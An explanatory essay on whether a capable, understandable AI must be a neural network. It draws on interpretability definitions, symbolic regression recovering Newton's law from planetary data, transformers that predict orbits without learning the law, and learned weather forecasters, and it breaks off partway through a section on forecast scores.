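# Must a Highly Capable and Understandable AI Be a Neural Network?

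## What the question asks, and what counts as understandable

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. The most capable AI systems of 2026, including the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks with billions of weights. People don't write these weights by hand and can't tell what the system knows by looking at them. Scientists and programmers record much of their knowledge in forms that people can read, such as physical laws, programs and lists of logical statements. AI researchers disagree over whether a system as capable as today's networks could take such a form.

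Much of the argument has taken place on the internet forum LessWrong, where the usual complaint is that neural networks are "giant inscrutable matrices" (a matrix is a table of numbers) and that people who want AI they can understand should build it from something else. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky is the best-known holder of that view. In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), 1a3orn answered that any system able to predict human writing as well as OpenAI's GPT-4 would be about as hard to understand, whatever its design, because people write about such a wide range of things. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the developer of Claude, shares the complaint but doesn't want to abandon neural networks. He wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that looking inside one shows "vast matrices of billions of numbers", and he wants better tools for examining them.

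People disagree about this question partly because they often mean different things by "be a neural network" and "understand."

### One step of learning

Suppose a taxi firm has lost its price list but kept its receipts, and wants to estimate fares from two inputs, the kilometres travelled and the number of suitcases. The smallest network for the job has one unit and two weights. The unit multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results. It outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative.

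The weights start at 0.5 and 1.0, and the first receipt is for a 2 km trip with 1 suitcase that cost €3. The unit's output is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1.0 = 2.0, which is €1 too low, so the squared error is 1. Gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates how the error responds to a small change in each weight. Raising the first weight by 0.01 raises the output by 0.02, because that weight multiplies the 2 km. The squared error then falls from 1 to about 0.96, a slope of roughly −4. The same change to the second weight gives a slope of roughly −2. Gradient descent then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, here by 0.05 times the slope. The first weight rises by 0.2 to 0.7 and the second by 0.1 to 1.1. The output for the same trip is now 2 × 0.7 + 1 × 1.1 = 2.5, and the squared error falls to 0.25.

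If the firm really charges €1 per kilometre and €1 per suitcase, the second weight has just moved away from its correct value, because you can't tell from a single receipt which of the two weights was wrong. Training on receipts for other trips moves it back. Training a language model repeats this kind of step an enormous number of times, with billions of weights and text instead of receipts. Developers then usually freeze the weights. François Chollet, in the *Future of AI* chapter of *Deep Learning with Python*, describes the result as a big curve fitted to a large dataset.

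A person can inspect a trained network with two weights and describe what it computes as "a euro a kilometre". This stops working for large networks, partly because they have so many weights. Another reason is that single units often have no clear meaning. Amodei reports that when his colleagues examined single units inside language models, most responded to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts.

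### Other forms for the same knowledge

A substrate is a form in which a system can hold what it knows and does, and weights are one example. An explicit form is a substrate made of symbols with stated rules. For example, the taxi tariff can be written as the equation F = k + s, for k kilometres and s suitcases. Newton's law of gravitation is also an equation, and it gives the pull between two bodies from their masses and their distance apart. A computer can look for such equations by symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits given data.

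Programs add choices and repetition. For example, a program can refuse a trip longer than 50 km and otherwise add up the charges. Logical statements support deduction. A machine can derive the surcharge by rule from "every airport trip carries a surcharge" and "this trip goes to the airport", with no other knowledge of taxis or airports. Probabilistic models handle uncertain connections. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (Wentworth, 2022) uses a textbook example in which the season influences both the rain and the use of a garden sprinkler, either of which can wet the pavement and make it slippery. Each link carries probabilities, so someone who sees a slippery pavement can calculate the probability that it rained.

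Some AI systems are both neural networks and explicit forms. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) describes networks based on a logic that allows degrees of truth; after a step called crystallization, the weights themselves constitute a logical formula. Systems that combine a network with a separate explicit part are much more common. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, combined a search through possible moves with a network that judged positions. A person can read the search as a sequence of boards, as *Limits to Legibility* points out, but cannot read the network's judgement this way, and that judgement was the more important part. Today's AI products are mixtures as well. *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), an opinion column in Infobae, recounts how Anthropic accidentally published the code of its programming assistant Claude Code, which wraps more than 500,000 lines of ordinary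 software around a language model. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of pure neural networks, counts such products as a victory for combining networks with explicit rules. The victory is limited, because by the column's own description the software manages permissions, tools and memory while the expertise still comes from the model.

One of the two main routes into explicit form is distillation, which starts from a model that already works and trains or derives a second, usually simpler model that reproduces its behaviour. McCoy (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, replaced the whole process by which a network builds its internal representations with a single equation. The network's behaviour was largely unchanged, both in small networks that handle lists and in language models doing arithmetic, logic, code and language. The rest of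 each network stayed the same, so only part of it was distilled. A distilled version is faithful if it matches the original on inputs that weren't used to make it.

Program synthesis, the other route, constructs a program automatically from examples or from a description of what it should do. AlexNot, which Case and Danger present in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), contains no neural network. It generates candidate programs, varies the promising ones in a process modelled on evolution, and prefers those that describe the data most compactly. Its makers offer it as proof that readable reasoning can do more than most people expect, but they do not want the field to go back to purely symbolic AI.

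### Learner, finished system, author

A network can play three roles in the taxi firm's fare estimator. It can be the learner, the procedure that acquires the knowledge from the receipts. It can be the finished system, which gives customers a price. It can also be the author of something else, as when the owner has a chatbot write a ten-line fare program.

The firm might train the two-weight network, notice that both weights have settled near 1, and put F = k + s on its website. It would use the network for learning and then discard it. If the chatbot writes the program instead, no network runs when the customer asks for a price, even though a network with billions of weights wrote the code. The owner can read all ten lines without knowing how the chatbot works. A clerk who remembers the tariff could also type in the program, with no network involved at any stage. But the firm's telephone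 line has to turn a mumbled address into text. Hand-written rules have never done that well, and in practice the finished system includes a network.

The author can also produce a network. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the weights of small networks directly in code, and banned gradient descent and any other training. The closely related *Spec2Weights* (2026) is about certifying networks that a language model writes from a specification, a precise statement of what a system must or must not do.

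Understanding a learning algorithm is also different from understanding what it learns. The update rule in the taxi example takes a few lines to state, and essentially the same rule produces the billions of unreadable weights in a language model. In *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025), Cole Wyeth suspects that this is general, and that someone could write a fairly short algorithm for intelligence whose contents would look like noise after enough learning. He calls this intuitive speculation. Still, even if a proposed learning algorithm is clean and readable, people may not be able to read what it learns.

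### Three senses of "understandable"

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that machine-learning papers kept claiming interpretability without defining it, and he distinguished several meanings. A model has simulatability if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. It has decomposability if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The third notion, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training algorithm. Mathematicians can prove that training a plain weighted sum reaches a unique solution, but they have no such guarantee for deep networks. Lipton separated all three from explanations given after the fact, such as a caption or a highlighted patch of an image, which can be useful without showing how the model works but can also mislead. *Interpretable ML Under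 the Microscope* (2026) still calls interpretability "ill-defined" and sorts models by Lipton's three notions.

Two of those notions concern the finished system. One is that a person can follow its steps, and the other is that a person knows what its parts stand for. A third sense, missing from Lipton's list, is that a person can check a claim about the system's behaviour, for example that it never quotes a negative fare. This sense matters to anyone who has to vouch for a system. A system can be understandable in any one of these senses without the others.

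Take this program:

```
def g1(a, b):
    if a > 50: return None
    return a + b
```

Anyone who knows a little programming can work out the program's output for every input, but nothing in the code reveals that a is kilometres and b is suitcases. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned that AI researchers fooled themselves with names. A programmer who calls his main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needed to show. McDermott's advice, quoted in the blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023), was to call it G0034 and see whether anyone still believed in it. Yudkowsky uses a similar test in *Truly Part of You*. If the English words in "happiness is a state of mind" are replaced with random codes, a reader can no longer tell whether the statement is about happiness or hamburgers. Wentworth makes the same point about the sprinkler model. Its mathematics doesn't use the labels, so the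 name "rain" gives us no more reason to think a node tracks rain than we would have for an unlabelled unit in a network. NEO, a system from the Korean institute KAIST, is designed to work without descriptive names. According to Spider's Web's *Algorytm nie zgaduje następnego ruchu. Buduje własne teorie* (2026), it explains the difference between two pictures as a short sequence of operations, in symbols that may look like random labels. A person can still trace each step, and can presumably recover a label's meaning by running the operation and watching what moves.

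In a list of a million rules like "from Station Road to the airport after midnight, add €4", each rule is clear, but nobody can hold them all in mind. Lipton concluded that long rule lists and deep decision trees can be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also noted that a large model can take few steps to use. A tree of yes-or-no questions twenty levels deep has over a million endpoints, but reaching any single answer takes only twenty questions. Scale also counts against the claim in Wentworth's title, as a reply to his post points out. A method with 5 unlabelled parameters is easier to understand than one with 5,000, but the difference between a trillion and a quadrillion hardly matters.

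A person can sometimes check how a system behaves without being able to read it. Both weights in the taxi unit, 0.7 and 1.1, are above zero, so a larger input can never produce a lower fare on any trip, and a person can establish this without knowing what either input means. A system can also be easy to read but hard to check. One example is the procedure that starts with a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats. A child can follow this procedure, but no one has proved that it always reaches 1.

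A language model does badly on all three counts, though on the first the obstacle is the number of steps, since each one is simple arithmetic. According to *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026), complete knowledge of such low-level parts leaves the behaviour of the whole opaque. Mechanistic interpretability tries to supply the missing meaning after training. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines it as translating a network's inner computations into algorithms that people can understand. Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic had found more than 30 million meaningful features in one medium-sized model, and that even a small model might contain a billion or more.

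### Four questions for each case

We can test a claim that a system has moved away from neural networks, or that it cannot, by asking four questions. What did the learning? What form does the finished system take? How much performance did the change gain or lose? What can a person now read, predict or check? The answers can vary widely within a single experiment, as the hand-written networks of Mehta and colleagues show.

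Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's language model, wrote code that set every weight of a small transformer, the network design that underlies current language models. It saw the network's accuracy on 200 examples and revised the weights, usually for 30 to 50 rounds. Most of the learning happened before the experiment began, because Claude drew on knowledge of algorithms that it had gained through gradient descent.

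Performance depended on the task. On 13 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and multiplication, every run reached 100% accuracy on 2,000 unseen examples, and the smallest perfect networks had a median of 166 parameters. On four language tasks, the networks were about a thousand times larger. On three of these, they did clearly better than always guessing the most common answer, but they failed on the fourth, recognising paraphrases. Such comparisons can also hide a loss of understandability. Lipton noted that simple linear models often match networks only after people have heavily reworked the inputs, which then no longer have an obvious meaning.

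What a person can now do is the hardest of the four to settle. To test readability, Mehta and colleagues had Claude describe each network in at most 200 words, then had a fresh session rebuild the network from the description. The rebuilt algorithmic networks all scored 100%, and the language networks lost about 1.4 points on average. However, a language model may succeed at prediction or reconstruction by using its own knowledge, and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that such models can bypass the explanation they are supposed to be using. Mehta and colleagues therefore ran a control without the description. On the algorithmic tasks, the control networks had about 2,000 times as many parameters as the originals, compared with 1.74 times for networks rebuilt from the description, so the descriptions did carry information. The reader in this test was still Claude, not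 a person.

One of the networks is simple enough for anyone to follow. It finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly replacing them with their difference and the smaller of the two. From (18, 12) it goes to (6, 12), (6, 6), (0, 6) and (6, 0), where it stays, and 6 is the answer. The network does this with three units, repeated 1,000 times. The researchers caution that they tested only three-digit numbers. A reader who has followed the steps can see why that matters without running any tests. The pair (999, 1) needs exactly 1,000 rounds, and from (2000, 1) the network would stop at (1000, 1), about a thousand rounds before reaching the answer.

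## Planetary motion: Newton's law found by people and by machines

Astronomers could predict where the planets would appear in the sky long before anyone knew why they moved that way. Going from good tables of planetary positions to a law of gravitation took about a century, and AI researchers have been trying to repeat that step by machine since the 1970s. In one experiment, researchers trained a neural network on planetary data, then replaced it with an equation that predicted better. In another, a much larger network predicted orbits very well but showed no sign of having found the law.

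### From Brahe's tables to Newton's law

In the late sixteenth century the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets more accurately than anyone before him. Records like these can support good forecasts without a theory. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, give the example of Mayan astronomers, who predicted events in the sky from cycles and correlations without mathematical laws.

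Johannes Kepler inherited Brahe's records and spent years on the orbit of Mars. Earlier astronomers had described it with circles added to circles. According to *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), Kepler's decisive move was to drop these and look for one simple curve that could generate the observations. *Celestial Machine Learning* (Khoo, Rajiv and colleagues, 2023) identifies two changes of viewpoint he also needed. He worked out positions relative to the Sun, because a sighting of Mars gives its direction from the moving Earth, and he treated the orbit as lying in a flat plane. Seen that way, Mars follows an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. In 1619 he published a law that connects the planets: the square of the time a planet takes to go round the Sun is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun.

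Newton's law follows from Kepler's in a few lines if we treat the orbits as circles. A planet that circles the Sun at distance r in time T moves at speed 2πr/T. The Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens had shown that a body moving in a circle accelerates towards the centre by its speed squared divided by the distance, so the planet's acceleration is 4π²r/T². The factor 4π² is the same for every planet, so the acceleration is proportional to r/T². By Kepler's law, T² is proportional to r³, so the acceleration is proportional to r/r³, or 1/r².

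We can check this on Mars, measuring distance in units of the Earth's distance from the Sun and time in years. In these units, r, T and the acceleration are all 1 for the Earth. Mars has r = 1.524 and T = 1.881, so its acceleration, r/T², is 1.524/1.881², or 0.431 times the Earth's. The inverse square of its distance, 1/r², is 1/1.524², which is also 0.431.

Force is mass times acceleration, so the Sun's pull on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass divided by r². The planet pulls back equally hard on the Sun, so the force must also be proportional to the Sun's mass. This gives F = GMm/r², where M is the Sun's mass, m is the planet's mass and G is a constant.

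Kepler's laws don't explain why the orbits are ellipses. Newton proved that a planet pulled by an inverse-square force must move in an ellipse. His law also covers motion that Kepler's laws don't, such as an apple's fall. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as an apple on a tree. If the same force pulls on both, the Moon's acceleration should be the apple's 9.8 metres per second squared divided by 60², or about 0.0027. Calculating it as 4π²r/T² from the Moon's distance r and its period T of 27.3 days gives the same value. The law also explains why T²/r³ is the same for every planet. It equals 4π²/GM, where M is the Sun's mass, so astronomers can calculate the Sun's mass from its planets' orbits, and Jupiter's from its moons' orbits.

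Kepler called his work on Mars "celestial physics" and was looking for causes, so he would have rejected the claim that he was only fitting curves. Shalyt and colleagues judge such advances in hindsight by whether they compress more phenomena into a simpler and more powerful mathematical structure, which Newton's law clearly does.

### How a computer searches for a formula

Symbolic regression automates the step from a table of data to a formula. Suppose a computer has the distances of Venus, Earth, Mars and Jupiter and their accelerations, worked out as above: 1.912, 1, 0.431 and 0.037. The user chooses which symbols the formulas may contain, for example r, numbers and the signs of arithmetic. The program writes some random formulas, tunes any numbers in them, and measures how far each formula misses the data. It keeps the better ones and makes new ones from them, by changing a symbol or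 by grafting part of one formula onto another. Most of the new formulas are worse. After many rounds the program reports the best formula it has found at each length:

| Formula for the acceleration | Number of symbols | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| a constant, such as 0.7 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 1 ÷ r | 3 | 0.23 |
| 1 ÷ (r × r) | 5 | 0.0004 |

A longer formula can always do at least as well on these four planets. With enough terms it would match all four exactly by fitting the rounding errors in their distances and periods, but it would probably be useless for Saturn. So the program has to balance error against length. PySR, an open-source program used in several of the experiments below, scores each formula by its gain in accuracy over the next shorter one, relative to the added length. In the table, going from one symbol to three cuts the error to a bit over a third of its value. Going from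 three to five divides it by more than 500, and no further step can bring a gain like that.

*Toward an artificial intelligence physicist for unsupervised learning* (Wu and Tegmark, 2019) scores a theory by adding the bits needed to write it down to the bits needed to write down its errors. Under its convention, the fraction 3/2 takes 3 bits, while a decimal such as 1.4999917, held to the paper's usual precision, takes about 33. If training produces 1.4999917, changing it to 3/2 lowers the total unless the errors then take more than about 30 extra bits to write down. It hardly matters for prediction whether gravity weakens with the distance to the power 2 or to the power 1.99999314, but it matters a great deal to a physicist.

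Their program, which they called a toy, trained several small neural networks at once and let each specialise in the part of the data it predicted best. It then converted the networks into formulas. In simulated worlds that mixed gravity, electromagnetism, springs and bouncing, its squared errors were typically about a billion times smaller than those of an ordinary network of similar complexity. It usually recovered whole numbers and fractions in the laws exactly.

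This work belongs to a line that began with BACON, a program that Pat Langley presented in 1977. Khoo and colleagues sort the modern methods into three kinds. SINDy picks a few terms from a fixed list, so it fails if the right term isn't on the list. Eureqa and PySR evolve formulas as described above. AI Feynman recovered a hundred equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. It trains a neural network on the data and uses it to test whether the unknown formula has symmetries or splits into parts that the program can solve separately.

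The number of possible formulas makes the search difficult for all of them. Ten symbols can form 100,000 strings of length five and 100 billion billion of length twenty. Gradient descent can't guide the search directly, because there is no small step from a plus sign to a multiplication sign.

People found the law of gravitation in stages, and a program can do the same. *Data-driven Progressive Discovery of Physical Laws* (2026) describes a program that takes the distances, periods and masses of orbiting bodies, finds Kepler's third law, and combines it with the formula for circular motion to reach the law of gravitation. The program had an advantage over Newton because its data included the masses, and astronomers know the Sun's mass only because they already have a law of gravitation.

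### A network first, a formula second

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, used the motions of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) but didn't supply their masses. They took the data from a NASA database that gives positions every half hour, trained on thirty years of it, starting in 1980, and kept three more years for testing.

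We can observe how each body accelerates, but not the thirty separate pulls that combine to cause that acceleration, and each pull depends on an unknown mass. A direct search for the formula would have to add up those pulls for every candidate formula while also finding all 31 masses. The researchers estimated that this would take orders of magnitude longer than their method, which first used a neural network to separate the pulls.

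The program was a graph network, which treats the bodies as points and joins every pair with a line, 465 lines in all. One small neural network, called the edge function, serves every line. It takes the displacement from one body to the other and one adjustable number for each body, and outputs an arrow with a length and a direction. For each body, the program adds up the arrows from all its lines, divides by the body's adjustable number, and compares the result with the body's true acceleration. Gradient descent then corrects the weights of the edge function and the 31 adjustable numbers together. Because the program divides by a body's number to get its acceleration, the arrows come to represent forces and the numbers come to represent masses.

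The formula search began only after training, which made it much easier. The researchers extracted the edge function from the trained system, recorded its output for 500 pairs of bodies, and had PySR look for a formula that reproduced it using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. PySR tested over a hundred million formulas. The best-scoring one was Newton's law, written as F = −GM₁M₂**r**/r³. The bold **r** is an arrow of length r, so the strength of the force falls with the square of the distance, not the cube.

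The masses were less accurate at first, with an average error of 9.1%. The researchers then replaced the edge function with the formula and fitted the masses again, which cut the error to 1.6%. The remaining errors arise because a planet's mass cancels out of its own acceleration, so the mass can be measured only by its effect on other bodies. Mercury and Venus have no moons, and their masses were among those that were hard to determine.

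The formula also predicted better than the network it came from. The squared relative error of the network's accelerations averaged about 0.2%, so they were typically off by 4 or 5%. When the researchers ran the network forward on its own predictions, the planets drifted off course after several months. The formula with the network's masses stayed closer to the real orbits. Over the three test years, the formula with the refitted masses did as well as Newton's law with the correct masses. Lemos and colleagues attribute the formula's better predictions to the search's preference for simple formulas, and say the formula should also hold for a galaxy, which is far outside the network's training data.

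Here a neural network did the learning, and the finished system contains no network. However, the researchers had built a good deal of physics into the learner. They assumed that forces act between pairs of bodies and add up, that acceleration is force divided by mass, and that two bodies pull on each other equally and in opposite directions. They used only relative positions, and they rotated the whole solar system at random during training so that no direction in space would be special. They also gave the learner the logarithm of the distance, which turns an inverse-square law into a straight line. Lemos and colleagues say the discovery was only possible with such assumptions. Newton had to work out the second and third laws of motion himself, which was arguably the harder part.

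### A network that predicts orbits without the law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems, without building in those assumptions or any other physics. Each solar system was a long sequence of planet positions, and the transformer learned to predict the next position the way a language model predicts the next word.

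Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, meaning they accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. One step ahead, their squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that always repeats the last position, and a hundred steps ahead it was about 1,000 times smaller.

To test whether the transformer had also learned Newton's mechanics, the researchers built what they call an inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is the kind of guess it tends to make when it generalises from a few examples. A physicist who gets a few readings of some unknown quantity in a solar system will guess that it depends on the masses, positions and velocities. These make up the state of the system, which in Newton's mechanics determines everything that happens next.

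The probe checks whether the trained network guesses in the same way. The researchers made 100 small datasets, each labelling 100 points on orbits with a different simple function of the state. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the transformer on each dataset, meaning they trained it a little further, and collected all 100 copies' predictions for new orbits. If the transformer bases its predictions on the state, two orbits in similar states should get similar predictions from each copy. For comparison, the researchers ran the same test on a simple model that received the true state as its input. The transformer did poorly, often giving similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

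To test gravity directly, they then fine-tuned the transformer to output the strength of the force on a planet. They applied it to five random samples of solar systems and used PySR to find a formula for its answers in each sample. In the table, m₁ is the planet's mass and m₂ is the star's.

| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂/r² |
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
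| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance at all. I wouldn't read them as laws the network has learned, because symbolic regression always returns a formula, and here the researchers had allowed it sines, cosines and exponentials. The table does show that no short formula fitted the network's answers consistently. The test was fair, since the model that received the true state yielded Newton's law in all five samples.

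Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in a transformer trained on records of Othello games. Its top predicted move was legal 99.9% of the time. In the probe, it scored 0.703 for treating identical boards alike and 0.624 for telling different boards apart, where 1 is perfect. An untrained transformer scored 0.708 and 0.843. When the researchers fine-tuned another kind of network to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the right one. It had kept as much information about the board as it needed to predict legal moves. Training on games still helped with a related task. After further training to predict which colour had more pieces, the transformer was right 95.6% of the time, against 75.4% for one that hadn't first been trained on games.

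### Why the network missed the law

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure with the planets to three ordinary design choices. The first was how the transformer received positions. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word. Each word starts out as a random list of 768 numbers, so the starting numbers don't reflect that bin 3,500 is closer to bin 3,501 than to bin 12. The network has to learn the layout of space from the data.

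The transformer learned the bins' positions only roughly. Liu and colleagues looked for a linear probe, a simple weighted sum of those 768 numbers that would recover a bin's true position. The best probe reached an R² of about 0.86, and when they plotted a circular orbit as the network represented it, the circle came out as a fuzzy cloud. Gravity depends on distance, and a network can't compute distances well from imprecise positions.

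Using fewer bins helped a lot in small experiments, where doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. The simpler remedy was to drop the bins and give the transformer the coordinates as plain numbers, so that nearby points had similar inputs from the start. Vafa and colleagues had tried that and found it worse, because a network predicting many steps ahead uses its own predictions as inputs. With plain numbers, small errors grew until the predicted planet fell into the Sun or flew off into space. Liu and colleagues' second change was to add random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to handle slightly wrong inputs. After that, plain numbers worked better than bins at every amount of data they tried.

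The improved transformer still didn't compute forces. The third change was to limit how many past positions it could see, which is its context length. The researchers probed the inside of the network for the force on the planet and for the measurements of its ellipse, such as its length and width:

| Past positions the network sees | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
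| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With a hundred positions, the network can fit an ellipse through them and continue along the curve, much as Kepler would have done. Two positions are too few to fit the ellipse, but they are enough for Newton's approach. If the last two positions are A and B, a planet under no force would continue in a straight line at the same speed and arrive at 2B − A. The true next position differs from this by approximately the acceleration times the square of the time step. So to predict well when given only A and B, a network must compute something very close to the force.

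The longer context gave better predictions, because noise in any one position has less effect on an ellipse fitted to a hundred positions. This weakens the hope that a network trained only to predict will learn the underlying mechanism. In this experiment, training for accurate prediction favoured Kepler's approach, and the researchers got Newton's by giving the network less context.

They also chose a context of two because they knew that Newton's mechanics needs only the current position and velocity. That is a hint, though a much weaker one than Lemos and colleagues gave. A context of two was enough because every orbit in Liu and colleagues' simulations had a star of the same mass. Two positions reveal nothing about the star's mass, so a network would need at least three in the simulations of Vafa and colleagues, where stars ranged from half to five times the Sun's mass. Liu and colleagues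 point out that their network never outputs a law. It represents the force in a form that a probe can find, but only if somebody already knows to look for it.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the original transformer had learned the physics, but that the fine-tuning meant to reveal this knowledge destroyed it. They repeated the experiment without changing the trained network, using only a linear probe to read out the force. On 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits, the probe's answers had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 after full fine-tuning. A probe applied directly to the raw positions reached 0.45, so much of the first probe's accuracy came from the network's processing. They also found that fine-tuning had weakened the network's representation of speed and distance but not of mass. They attribute this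 to the narrow data used for fine-tuning, in which every star had the mass of the Sun.

I find this convincing for the test on our own solar system, which has only one star, but less so for the five strange formulas, because Vafa and colleagues describe fine-tuning that version on thousands of systems with varying stars. A correlation of 0.91, or an R² of about 0.83, is also far from an exact law, and the formula that Internò and colleagues extracted contained 1/r² plus a leftover term that they treat as noise. The two groups are partly answering different questions. One asked what information the network contains, and the other asked whether the network uses it on a new task. Replacing the network with an equation requires the information to be there, and the case of Lemos and colleagues suggests that this can be enough. Relying on the network in new situations requires that it use the information.

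### What the short law depends on

Newton's law is short because it is written in terms of distance, mass and force, and the search for a formula is much harder without the right variables. Khoo and colleagues tested this by giving AI Feynman positions as seen from the Earth, the Sun and Mars in 1601 and 1602, and asking it for a formula for the distance between Mars and the Sun. The shortest formulas came from the Mars-centred and Earth-centred data and fitted badly. The better-fitting formulas came from the Sun-centred data, and the first was r = √(x² + 1.178y²). That is nearly Pythagoras's theorem for a flat orbit tilted against the axes, so it captures the flatness that Kepler assumed but not yet the ellipse. When the researchers supplied angles in the sky instead of x, y and z, none of the formulas matched the ellipse.

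Shah, Khoo and colleagues (2025) had the same problem with the Moon in *Rediscovering the Lunar Equation of the Centre with AI Feynman*. They used AI Feynman to look for the correction that astronomers apply because the Moon moves faster when it is closer to the Earth. The program found the simplest version of it, but only after the researchers had prepared the data and narrowed the search. They name the reliance on experts to choose the coordinates as a key limitation.

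The choice of variables also matters if the system stays a neural network. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* describes a thought experiment in which an inventor gives Emperor Rudolf II, Kepler's patron, a mechanical neural network. In one version, the machine learns to predict Mars's position in the sky directly from the date. In the other, it first computes the positions of Earth and Mars from a simple orbital model with a few adjustable numbers, then converts them into a direction in the sky. Both versions could forecast Mars's position, but Kepler could match parts of the machine to features of the orbit only in the second.

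No machine has yet come up with something like the idea of force. Shalyt and colleagues divide discoveries in physics into new solutions, new equations and new mathematical frameworks. They list AI examples for the first two, including formulas found by symbolic regression and by language models, and put a question mark under the third. They also worry that the field is moving away from formulas altogether, towards networks that predict well but explain little, even for problems such as the weather, where physicists already have the equations.

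Even with the right law, some knowledge has to be stored as data. To forecast the motion of the 31 bodies that Lemos and colleagues used, we need 31 masses, plus three numbers for each body's starting position and three for its starting velocity. We can't derive these 217 numbers, or the constant G, from Newton's law. They are still far fewer than the roughly 49 million numbers needed to list the bodies' positions every half hour for thirty years. How much a law shortens the description depends on the subject. No law lets us work out the world's capital cities, so a system that knows them has to store them one by one.

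## Weather forecasting: known equations against learned networks

Air is a fluid that obeys Newton's laws of motion, so weather forecasters already know the equations they need. Since the 1950s they have made forecasts by solving those equations on computers. In the past few years, neural networks that were not given the equations have overtaken the physics-based models on most measures of accuracy. However, the networks learned from data that the physics-based models had helped to produce.

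### A forecast from the equations

A physics-based forecast divides the atmosphere into boxes and stores a few numbers for each one, such as temperature, humidity, pressure and wind. Newton's second law gives the acceleration of the air. Suppose the pressure on the western side of a 100 km wide box near the ground is 1 hectopascal (about a thousandth of normal air pressure) higher than on its eastern side. This difference pushes the air eastwards with an acceleration of about 0.0008 metres per second squared, which adds half a metre per second to the wind in ten minutes. Other equations describe the heat, air and water that pass between neighbouring boxes. The computer calculates every box's values a few minutes ahead, uses those to calculate the next few minutes, and repeats this to forecast up to fifteen days ahead.

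The equations can't describe anything smaller than a box. The boxes are about 10 km wide in HRES, the high-resolution model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), and many clouds are smaller. So the model also needs approximate formulas, called parametrizations, which estimate small-scale effects from a box's averages. For example, one traditional formula for cloud cover gives no cloud until the relative humidity RH passes a threshold. If the threshold is 80%, the share of the box under cloud is 1 − √((1 − RH)/0.2), so at 95% humidity clouds cover half the box. Modellers tune the threshold to match observations. Smaller boxes reduce the need for such formulas, but halving the boxes' width takes about eight times as much computing, because there are four times as many boxes and the time steps must be half as long.

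A forecast also needs a starting point. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes how the centre combines readings from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with a recent short-range forecast. This process, called data assimilation, produces a complete estimate of the current weather, called an analysis. Small errors in the analysis grow quickly, so ECMWF also runs 50 forecasts from slightly different starting points. This set, called an ensemble, shows how uncertain the outlook is.

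### A forecast from past weather

*GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) presents a learned weather forecaster from Google DeepMind. The model takes the weather now and twelve hours ago and predicts the weather twelve hours from now. It then treats that prediction as the current weather and repeats the process, taking thirty steps to make a fifteen-day forecast. Each weather map has 84 numbers at each of about a million points, or 87 million numbers.

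GenCast learned from weather data for 1979 to 2018 in ERA5, a reanalysis dataset. To make a reanalysis, ECMWF runs data assimilation on decades of old observations with a single physics-based model. No weather balloon measured the wind 5 km above most of the Pacific on a given day in 1985, but ERA5 has a value for it because the model calculated one from observations made elsewhere.

A network's forecasts also depend on how its developers score it during training. Suppose that, given today's weather, London is equally likely to reach 34°C or 40°C in three days. A network trained to minimise squared error scores best by forecasting the average, 37°C, although neither outcome is 37°C. Most early learned forecasters were trained this way. GenCast instead starts from random noise and refines it step by step into one plausible weather map, much as an image generator produces a picture. Some runs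 would give 34°C and others 40°C, and fifty runs together form an ensemble of possible forecasts.

### Scores from 2019 to 2026

Price and colleagues compared GenCast with ECMWF's ensemble on 2019 weather, using fifty forecasts from each. Their main measure, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), is the forecasts' average distance from what happened, minus an amount that grows with the spread among the forecasts. Lower scores are better. If the temperature is 30°C, three forecasts of 28, 30 and 32 score 0.44, while three forecasts of 28 score 2.

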